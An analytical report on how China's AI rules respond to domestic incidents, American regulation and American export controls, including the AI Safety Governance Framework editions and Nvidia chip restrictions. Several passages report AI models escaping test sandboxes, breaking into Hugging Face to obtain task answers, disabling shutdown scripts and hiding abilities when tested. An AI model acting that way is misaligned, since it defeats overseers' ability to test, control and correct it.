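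A test of this idea may have begun in August 2026. Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox from the British government's AI Security Institute (The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026)). A sandbox is a sealed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Kimi K3 didn't try to attack other companies, whereas models from American developers had recently escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations. Frontier Security's founder was more worried that anyone can download Kimi K3 and that it has no guardrails against hacking.

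Judging by past incidents, the Kimi K3 escape is unlikely to prompt a Chinese rule. It happened in a test, foreigners reported it, and nobody in China was hurt. The third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out the next month, but the first two versions had also appeared in September, so the timing isn't evidence of a reaction. That same month, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. If officials tighten the rules on AI models' hacking abilities, that fear may matter more than Kimi K3, much as ChatGPT mattered more than any Chinese chatbot in 2023.

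### The cycle of control and growth

Singer and Sheehan, who link tighter control to periods when China's leaders feel strong, look for the cause in confidence about technology and the economy rather than in particular incidents. Their 2025 study divides the years since 2017 into four eras:

| Era | How leaders saw China's position | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up in AI, with growth around 6.5% | Heavy investment, few rules |
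| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with or ahead of America in some areas, strong growth in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, weak economy | Softer generative AI rule |
| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek's success, economy still weak | Uncertain |

This account is strongest for the generative AI rule. ChatGPT's release can explain why officials wrote a rule, but not why they made it so much milder between April and July 2023. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. The planning ministry, which is responsible for growth, signed the final version second, ahead of five other agencies. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the mood by titling an article "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

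The pattern doesn't fit everything as well. The crackdown on technology companies began in 2020, when the economy grew by only 2.3%. Singer and Sheehan also suggest that officials may have relaxed about chatbots because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Tiananmen does less damage than a post that millions share. If that is right, part of the loosening came from a better understanding of the technology, not from feeling behind.

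When Singer and Sheehan published their study in July 2025, the two factors in their theory pointed in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. DeepSeek had restored confidence in Chinese AI, but investment in Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by almost half in a year. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tighter control and expected more if the economy improved.

Much of what followed looks like tightening. In Shanghai alone, a campaign that started in April 2025 had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents by June, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The labelling rule took effect in September. In April 2026 the CAC summoned the operators of three ByteDance products for failing to label AI content properly (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*,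 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) count four new measures within a few weeks that spring: the companion rule, a procedure for ethics reviews of AI, standards for humanoid robots, and a draft rule on virtual humans.

Other evidence points the other way. The CAC approved chatbots faster in 2026 than in 2025, and the guidelines on agents were partly meant to promote their use. In their 2026 article on companions, Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC would apply such strict duties to every chatbot, because that would hurt Chinese companies in the AI competition. They thought that China's progress had made regulators somewhat bolder, but not enough to take that step. They were right, as the final rule exempted ordinary assistants.

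Beijing has therefore become stricter about harm to users and content labelling, and more lenient about bringing products to market. This mixture fits the theory, but so would almost any outcome when confidence and growth move in opposite directions. A year in which both rise or both fall would be a stronger test.

The two accounts also explain more together than either does alone. Incidents and foreign shocks seem to determine what officials regulate, while confidence affects how strict they are and how long they wait. When Zao caused an outcry in 2019, policy was permissive, and officials quickly issued a vague rule. Companion apps were already causing trouble in 2023, when Beijing was worried about falling behind, but the CAC drafted a detailed rule only after DeepSeek had restored Beijing's confidence.

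### What a Chinese AI accident would lead to

After a serious and well-publicised accident, the company responsible would probably receive orders from regulators within days or weeks, as Toutiao and the carmakers did. Officials might produce a stopgap rule in about three months, as they did after Zao. A detailed draft would probably take between four months and a year, judging by the generative AI rule, the companion rule and the clause on riders. The algorithm and deepfake rules took much longer, but they date from when the CAC had no registry, few technical standards and little experience of AI, so they are a poor guide to its speed now.

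The new rule would probably cover the kind of product that failed. If an AI agent emptied thousands of bank accounts, for example, regulators might require human approval for payments and testing before release. None of the earlier triggers involved a training run or an unreleased model, and the 2023 rule still exempts AI that a company doesn't offer to the public. The CAC would most likely write the new rule too, and its experience is with services offered to the public. A product accident could therefore lead to strict Chinese rules within a year without slowing frontier training.

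Ethics review might reach further, because China's policy on ethics in science applies to researchers as well as to companies with products on sale. In April 2026, ten agencies issued a procedure that turned general principles into steps officials can check. Reviewers could in principle question a dangerous training project before it starts. But reviewing individual projects is much less restrictive than limiting computing power or requiring a pause between generations of models.

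An accident inside a laboratory, such as a model escaping during development and damaging other systems, would raise the issue of training more directly. But public outcry might not lead to new rules, because the company and the state would both have reasons to keep the accident secret. The security services could tightly restrict the developer without publishing any rule. Such restrictions might slow Chinese training, but the US government would have trouble detecting them, so it could not easily treat them as a reason for its own restraint.

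The largest effect would come from an accident that alarmed Xi. He has left AI rules mostly to others, but when he took charge of policy on tutoring and the pandemic, the government acted quickly and severely, with little concern for the economic cost. A limit on frontier training would need a similar decision from him. An accident in the United States might also prompt one, since the death in Florida influenced Chinese rules.

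## How China responds to American rules on American developers

Any influence of an American domestic rule on a binding Chinese one is harder to establish than the influence of the Florida case, because two countries can adopt similar rules without either copying the other.

### How to tell copying from coincidence

China's generative AI rule can't have been copied from Biden's executive order on AI safety, because the rule took effect in August 2023 and Biden signed the order at the end of October. The CAC had published its draft of the rule that April, two days before the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced a push for American AI rules. The dates alone would suggest that the United States was copying China.

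Shared wording is stronger evidence of copying, especially if it includes an arbitrary detail. Biden's order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. There is no technical reason to choose that exact number, so a Chinese rule with the same threshold would almost certainly be a copy. Broad phrases such as "human control" are much weaker evidence, because anyone worried about AI is likely to use them.

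Sometimes Chinese officials or their advisers cite the foreign model. Sheehan found that while the 2021 algorithm rule, which created China's registry of algorithms, was being drafted, an expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms that city agencies use. The mayor had set up that directory by executive order. Both registries publish short descriptions of what an algorithm does and sometimes of the data behind it, but New York's helps citizens check on their government, while China's covers private companies. Liu Deliang had proposed a Chinese registry in 2016, and the Chinese state has long kept registries of things as varied as construction projects and the colour of people's cars. Sheehan leaves open whether New York influenced the design, since China had its own reasons to build a registry.

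The hardest part of tracing Chinese policy to American rules is that both countries react to the same technical events. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to get the answers to a task. 张 (2026) discusses this break-in alongside Amodei's September essay calling for slower frontier development in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*. An American proposal and a Chinese document written after the break-in could easily raise the same worries independently. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes the change in Chinese official thinking largely to the technology itself, and partly to groups inside China that brought the issue to the leadership. To show that an American rule influenced a Chinese text, one would need to find something in the text that the shared event doesn't explain.

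### Safety institutes and company promises

China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes passes most of these tests. In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced their institutes to study and test advanced models. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI.

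China mainly borrowed the diplomatic role of the Western institutes. CnAISDA is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks rather than a new agency with its own testers, and at first it mostly represented China in discussions abroad. The Western institutes had formed an international network without China in November 2024, so China had a reason to want an equivalent body whatever it thought of testing. CnAISDA also appeared only weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, and in June 2025 Washington dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name. China was therefore adopting the institution as its American model lost favour, which is the opposite of reciprocal restraint.

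Chinese companies have borrowed from American companies too. Since 2023, leading American developers have published frontier safety policies, in which a company names dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them and says what protections it will add at each threshold. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the third version of Google DeepMind's policy, which covers more types of risk than before. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish such policies. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

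In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments of their own through an industry alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and do safety research. The alliance works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT states in its report on managing AI risks from the same month, *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), that it drew widely on international initiatives and other economies' experience.

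The Chinese companies left out the most demanding part of the Seoul promises, the threshold beyond which a developer must stop. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, supplied thresholds in a risk framework they published in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross, for risks that include hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The framework is structured much like the Western policies, but developers are free to ignore it. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced that several models had crossed a key threshold on its monitoring platform. Such a finding might embarrass a developer, but Concordia AI has no power to make it stop.

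The promises and thresholds therefore look borrowed, but the originals came from company policies and an international summit. No American law required them at the time.

### Three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best place to follow official Chinese thinking about loss of control, because TC260 has published a new edition each September since 2024. The 2026 edition also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human work, so progress accelerates.

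| Edition | Loss of control | AI improving itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power | Not a separate concern |
| 2025 | Preventing it becomes a governing principle, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first |
| 2026 | Some models have reportedly resisted shutdown, deceived testers and broken into outside systems | Recursive self-improvement has begun to appear and may outrun human control |

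TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced in October 2023, shortly before Biden signed his order, so the series did not begin as a response to an American rule. Some of the ideas probably came from abroad. Version 1.0 listed loss of control as a risk, but Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI. Chinese experts seem to have taken up the concern from the international research debate before settling what the term meant.

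*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) argues that the 2025 edition of the framework was mainly for a Chinese audience. TC260 published an English translation, but it released the document at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. Within four months of the first edition, TC260 had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI content, later took effect. Ten days after the 2025 edition came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The framework can lead to binding requirements, but so far these have concerned products more than training.

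According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over very general AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes the danger as much closer. It now cites reports that models have disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their abilities when they detected a test, and hacked real systems to improve their scores. The last example closely matches the Hugging Face break-in. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed what they can foresee and control. TC260 also proposes studying common guidelines for catastrophic risks.

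This edition was probably not a reply to Amodei's proposal for a worldwide slowdown that would include China, although TC260 published it on 14 September 2026, two days after the proposal. TC260 released it at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and the two earlier editions had come out during the same event. Several research institutes and companies contributed to the text, which runs to about 130 pages in Chinese and English. They could not have written it in two days, although someone could have added a sentence or two.

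The wording points to a Chinese source, Xi Jinping. In one of its five principles, TC260 calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements, quotes Xi giving almost exactly this list in a speech that July. He had also used much of it at the Politburo study session in April 2025, two months before Amodei wrote.

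The concern about self-improvement was also older than Amodei's proposal. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned in July 2025 that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. By July 2026 the business press was covering the subject too. The Economic Observer's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) traced the idea to Western thinkers and pointed to recent systems from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It went much further than TC260 later did, proposing special licences for AI that does most of the work of AI research and a ban on developing fully self-improving AI without supervision. The focus on agents also had a domestic history. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that TC260 had made agent safety one of its six priorities for 2026. American technology and writing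 clearly influenced this debate, but China didn't need an American rule to prompt it.

On 14 September, a Foreign Ministry spokesman sharply rebuked Amodei, according to Lim's *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026). State television then interviewed Wen Yuheng, a law professor, about the new framework and the American calls for a slowdown. Wen called the argument for a slowdown one-sided, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He also said that regulators can use the framework, which is non-binding, as a yardstick when they supervise companies.

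TC260's 2026 text names the promotion of AI innovation as the "first priority", while treating the prevention of risks as the starting point and final goal. The 2024 edition has the same formula, so its use in 2026 does not by itself show that TC260 rejects the slowdown proposal. The 2026 text puts more weight on loss of control than the earlier edition but keeps the priority on growth, and a Chinese developer could agree with all of it without slowing its training.

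### Whether Beijing loosened when Washington did

If China copies American restraint, it might also copy American deregulation, as Abiri's theory of mutually assured deregulation implies. After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, Beijing instead kept adding specific rules, including rules on labelling AI-generated content and on AI companions. Approvals for new chatbots did speed up, but that trend began before the revocation.

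The better evidence for copied deregulation is the delay to China's comprehensive AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law to send to the national legislature. Its 2025 plan, published that May, replaced the draft with a general promise to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The change came four months after Trump's revocation, which fits copying, but also four months after DeepSeek's success, which gave officials a reason not to disturb a booming industry. The economy was also weak, and the CAC could already regulate through narrow rules and technical standards. Beijing held back a broad law while tightening specific rules, whereas Washington removed its main federal AI safety order without a comparable replacement.

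China's legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. In October 2025 it instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, supplying data and computing power, and improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. It gives later AI rules a basis in national law but places no detailed duties on developers.

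Work on a broader law has since picked up. The planning ministry called for faster progress in July 2026, and a statement that the work was speeding up followed in August. The United States had passed no comprehensive AI law for China to match, so the change seems to have domestic causes.

Depending on what it contains, this law could matter more for pacing than anything China has issued so far. A model law from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a dedicated AI regulator, set separate duties for developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) and require licences for high-risk activities. If developers needed a licence to train models, the state would have a direct way to slow frontier development. But the model law is an academic proposal, and a law that took the same approach as the Cybersecurity Law's new article would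 promote training more than restrain it.

### The June order and California's SB 53

Trump's June 2026 order made testing of new models voluntary, so Beijing had little to match. China published its guidelines on AI agents in May, before he signed the order, so they can't be a response to it. Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 is a more plausible case. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September that the company was releasing the model in stages, which resembles the order's idea of giving trusted partners a model before everyone else. But Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview from general release before the order, so Zhipu could have copied Anthropic or reached the same conclusion on its own about a model with strong hacking skills.

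California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is a stronger domestic rule because it is compulsory. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The 2025 edition of China's framework came out two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, and China passed its Cybersecurity Law amendment a month afterwards. The amendment and SB 53 both took effect on 1 January 2026, but this is a coincidence, as their contents have almost nothing in common.

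Chinese officials may well have studied both measures, as their advisers once studied New York's directory, but China has not adopted a similar binding duty in response. SB 53 also covers catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which China's generative AI rules do not cover.

SB 53 could influence China indirectly, by making American safety plans public and giving Chinese companies more to imitate. The commitments of December 2024 show that Chinese companies will adopt some foreign practices without an order from Beijing. But the companies left out the promise to stop, and they are likely to leave it out again if they imitate the American plans.

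### Whether an American rule has led to a Chinese limit

No American domestic rule is known to have led to a binding Chinese limit on frontier development. The closest case is China's algorithm registry, which New York's directory may have inspired. The CAC later turned the registry into something like a licence for chatbots. But New York's rule covered city agencies, and the registry controls public release, not training.

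Biden's order was the most relevant test, because it was the only federal rule that required reports on training frontier models. During the almost fifteen months it was in force, China made its testing of public chatbots more detailed but did not require developers to report large training runs.

China did not match Biden's order, but the order required little more than information, and Beijing may have seen no reason to answer it. The United States has never capped computing power or made its developers pause, so China has had no binding American limit to copy or exploit. China also did not relax its own rules in response to Biden's order, and it added new ones after Trump revoked it. This record fits poorly with the prediction by American opponents of regulation that China would take advantage of American rules.

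## How China responds to American restrictions aimed at China

China's responses to American export restrictions are much easier to trace than its responses to American domestic rules, because MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, usually announces them publicly, often within days. The responses have become stronger. In 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization about American chip controls. In 2025 it claimed the power to require licenses for foreign-made products that contained traces of Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment.

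### Restrictions and replies since 2022

| American measure | Chinese reply | Delay | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | 12 December 2022: complaint to the World Trade Organization | 2 months | Washington kept the controls |
| The same controls | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | 9 months | Washington tightened the controls |
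| 17 October 2023: tighter chip limits | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | 3 days | Both stayed in force |
| 2 December 2024: limits on high-speed memory chips, 140 more blacklisted organisations | 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | 1 day | China suspended the ban in November 2025 |
| 2 April 2025: tariffs on almost all imports | 4 April 2025: matching tariffs, licences for seven rare earths | 2 days | Both cut tariffs in May; the licences stayed |
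| 30 September 2025: affiliates rule | 9 October 2025: sweeping rare earth rules | 9 days | Both suspended their rules in November 2025 |
| 16 November 2026: rule on remote computing | 17 November 2026: protest and a threat | 1 day | No known countermeasure by early December |

Some of these pairs are less certain than others. MOFCOM announced the gallium and germanium licences nine months after the October 2022 controls, though timelines often present them as China's answer to those controls. The announcement came three days after the Netherlands, under American pressure, published its own limits on chipmaking equipment, and three days before the American treasury secretary arrived in Beijing. Either event explains the date better than the October controls do. The graphite licences came soon after the American rule, but they did little to American chipmakers because graphite mostly goes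 into batteries. The April 2025 entry began with a tariff, which limits what China can sell rather than what it can buy, but the table includes it because it led China to use rare earths against the United States for the first time.

The link between American restrictions and China's responses is clearest in December 2024 and October 2025, when China quickly answered with measures on materials that chipmakers need. In October 2025 it was responding to the affiliates rule, which extended American restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of, adding thousands of firms at once. China replied with rules on rare earths, batteries and industrial diamonds. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and promised export controls on important software.

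Both governments backed down after Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025. China suspended its October rules on 7 November, as Huld (2025) reports in *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?*, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule three days later. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the American suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China extended its own suspension to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

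Chinese officials probably had most of the October 2025 rules written before the American affiliates rule came out, since they could hardly have drafted such long lists of materials and technologies in the nine days between the two. American restrictions therefore explain the timing of China's retaliation better than they explain which tools it has built.

China's retaliation also became more effective. The United States made no concessions when China restricted exports of gallium and graphite. But after China began requiring licences for some rare earth exports in April 2025, some carmakers had to stop production because they lacked magnets. The United States restricted sales of chip design software to China that May, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal to resume rare earth shipments. Beijing probably learned that retaliation works when it restricts a material other countries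 can't quickly replace. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and building refineries elsewhere takes years.

### The legal tools that China copied

China's government objects to American export controls as "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning applying one country's laws to companies in another. However, it has copied many of the legal mechanisms behind them.

China first copied America's lists of restricted organisations. The American Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Washington added the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, and later that month China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said it would create an "Unreliable Entity List" of foreign companies that harm Chinese firms. It published the rules in 2020 but didn't list anyone until 2023, when it named two American arms makers over sales to Taiwan. It has used the list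 often since then. MOFCOM added more names on the same day as the October 2025 rare earth rules, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. One was TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and had found foreign-made parts in Huawei's. At the end of 2024 China also created a separate "control list" of organisations that can't receive its sensitive exports, which is closer to the American Entity List.

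The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 is China's counterpart to American financial sanctions. It lets the government freeze the Chinese assets of people and organisations that help to make or carry out foreign sanctions against China, refuse them visas and forbid anyone in China to deal with them. It also lets a Chinese company sue a business that harms it by obeying such sanctions. A multinational can therefore be penalised in one country for obeying the law of the other. The European Union has had a similar blocking law since 1996, so China did not copy the right to sue only from the United States.

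The rare earth rules of October 2025 copied the most ambitious American tools. Their centrepiece was MOFCOM's Notice 61, whose main clauses closely follow American rules:

| Subject | American rule | Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with home-country content | A licence if controlled American content exceeds a share of the value, usually 25% | A licence for listed goods if Chinese rare earths make up 0.1% of the value |
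| Foreign goods made with home-country technology | The foreign direct product rule: a licence if specified American technology, software or equipment was used to make them | A licence for listed goods made with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling |
| Goods sent on from one foreign country to another | A licence for controlled American goods | A licence for listed Chinese rare earths |
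| Companies that listed organisations own | Same restrictions at 50% ownership | Same restrictions at 50% ownership |
| Advanced chips | Special limits on making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below | Case-by-case review for logic chips at 14 nanometres or below |
| Paperwork | A warning on shipping documents that American law applies | A "compliance statement" to the next buyer |

The newsletter Geopolitechs matches the first two clauses to numbered paragraphs of the American regulations. The foreign direct product rule is the more important of the two models. Washington used it against Huawei in 2020 and against Chinese AI chips in 2022. Almost every advanced chip plant uses American equipment, so the rule allowed the United States to stop a Taiwanese factory from making chips for Huawei even though the chips never entered the United States. China's version works similarly for magnets,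 since few manufacturers anywhere can avoid Chinese rare earths or the methods for processing them.

The 0.1% threshold was very low. A listed foreign product worth $10,000 would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained $10 worth of Chinese rare earths. The American threshold is zero for a few items, including some advanced chipmaking equipment, but China's rule could have reached ordinary components. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a translation with a short summary, singles out devices and parts for semiconductors and AI among the foreign-made goods affected. In principle, a Dutch machine bound for a chip plant in Taiwan could have needed Beijing's approval.

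The licensing policy targeted the same uses as the American controls. MOFCOM would by default refuse applications for foreign military users and for organisations on its own lists and their subsidiaries, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It would review applications involving advanced chips, or AI research with potential military uses, case by case. The law firm White & Case explains in *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* that the compliance statements were meant to pass these duties down the supply chain, so that a buyer several steps away from China would know that Chinese law still applied.

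Notice 61 shares two arbitrary numbers with the American rules, the 50% ownership test and the 14-nanometre limit. The ownership test alone would be weak evidence of copying, because the American treasury has used the same figure in financial sanctions for years. But China introduced the test nine days after the affiliates rule, which makes a deliberate reply very likely. MOFCOM defended the notice by calling such controls "an internationally common practice", according to SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls*. That defence has some merit, but it is hard to reconcile with Beijing's objection to American rules of the same kind.

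Nobody knows how well Notice 61 would have worked, because China suspended its clauses on foreign-made goods three weeks before they were due to take effect on 1 December 2025. MOFCOM has few staff who could trace a magnet through factories in several countries, but it might not have needed them, because it could have refused rare earths to any manufacturer that ignored the rule.

China had its own version of the American affiliates rule within nine days, but it didn't match Biden's order requiring AI developers to report to the government. China seems to copy American law quickly when the copy gives it leverage over the United States, and a reporting duty on developers would give it none.

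### Refusing the chips that America offers

Beijing has also turned down chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, so that it could sell to China within the American limits. It sold about $4.6 billion worth in the quarter to April 2025, when Washington began to require a licence for the chip. In July the American government said it would approve sales again. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

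On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia said the chip had no backdoor. The suspicion had some basis, since members of Congress had proposed requiring location tracking in exported AI chips. In August Chinese officials reportedly discouraged domestic companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and in September the CAC reportedly told the largest companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October were about $50 million, roughly one-ninetieth of their level six months earlier.

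Washington then offered China the H200, a previously barred chip several times as powerful as the H20 for training. After meeting Xi in South Korea, Trump said he would allow sales to approved customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications individually. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that chips for China also had to pass through the United States, where they were subject to a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

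In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was Chinese approval, which each shipment needed as well as an American licence.

Two reports from the following months seem to conflict, but both are probably right, because Chinese officials let through small batches of H200s while holding back the rest. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the first deliveries in August. A month later Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, wrote that Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China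 withholds import approval* (2026) cites sources who said several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong.

The estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. That would be $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Perhaps Nvidia had yet to record most of the sales, or the estimate is too high. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips but gave no reason.

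China's refusal was selective. According to a report relayed by AsiaOne, officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should use Chinese chips where possible to run finished models (inference). James adds that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. A Chinese company could therefore train on Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre, while Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers kept more of the domestic market. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have also ordered more than three million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion in total.

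The companies clearly want more chips than Beijing allows. By October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost over six million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. So the Chinese government does sometimes hold back its own AI companies, including in ways that affect training. But this is a poor precedent for a slowdown, because Beijing accepts some delay now to make its developers less exposed to American decisions later, and when it rations the best foreign chips it favours the training that a slowdown would limit.

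Changes in American policy gave Beijing a reason to be cautious about relying on Nvidia chips. Within nine months in 2025, Washington restricted sales of the H20 chip to China, allowed them again and then offered the more powerful H200. A Chinese company that built its data centres around Nvidia chips would risk being cut off by the next change.

### Did restrictions cause the drive for self-reliance?

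China wanted to make its own chips long before the United States restricted its access to foreign ones. A national science plan in 2006 called for "indigenous innovation". In 2014 the government created a fund of about 139 billion yuan to invest in the chip industry. The Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025. Technological self-reliance was also a national priority in the Five-Year Plan that began in 2016, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*.

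The first large American cut-off came afterwards, in April 2018, when Washington barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts and nearly bankrupted it. Export restrictions therefore can't have started the policy. Smaller American controls had affected China earlier. In 2015, for example, the United States refused to let Intel supply chips for a Chinese supercomputer, and the next year China unveiled a faster one with Chinese processors. Its designers had been developing those processors for years, so even in this case the restriction seems to have made an existing project more important rather than started a new one.

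American restrictions led the Chinese state to spend more on chips and gave Chinese companies a reason to cooperate. In 2024 the state's chip fund raised a third round of 344 billion yuan, about two and a half times its first. Before 2018, Chinese technology companies had little reason to buy a worse local chip when Nvidia and Intel would sell them a better one. The state could set targets, but it struggled to create customers for local chips. American controls created those customers, because companies that couldn't rely on foreign supplies had to help Chinese suppliers improve. The best example is Huawei, which lost access to Taiwanese factories in 2020 and became the main Chinese designer of AI chips.

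Events in 2025 and 2026 were a partial test of whether China pursues self-reliance only because of American restrictions. When Washington offered to sell the H200, Beijing restricted imports rather than easing its push for self-reliance. This suggests that the policy no longer depends on what the United States currently allows, if it ever did. Supporters of the provocation theory could answer that customers are slow to trust a supplier that has cut them off, and the H20 episode supports that reply. Either way, Washington probably can't undo the policy now by selling more chips.

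### Beijing's replies in 2026

During the truce, China kept its strongest countermeasures suspended, and its reactions varied with the American measure. In June, when the US Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in the chip controls, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) only urged it to "correct its erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

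In August, China retaliated against American restrictions on Chinese goods ranging from cotton to drones. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) lists stricter controls on exports of drone parts to the United States, penalties for six organisations that had supported sanctions over Xinjiang, and a security investigation into imported printers and copiers. Most of these measures covered roughly the same subjects as the American ones. According to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026), China's commerce ministry called them "generally restrained" and threatened more if Washington went further.

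The rule of 16 November, which limits Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, was a harder test. It threatened the arrangement that let them train abroad, and it came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On 17 November, the Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it went against what the two countries had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The same day, MOFCOM promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

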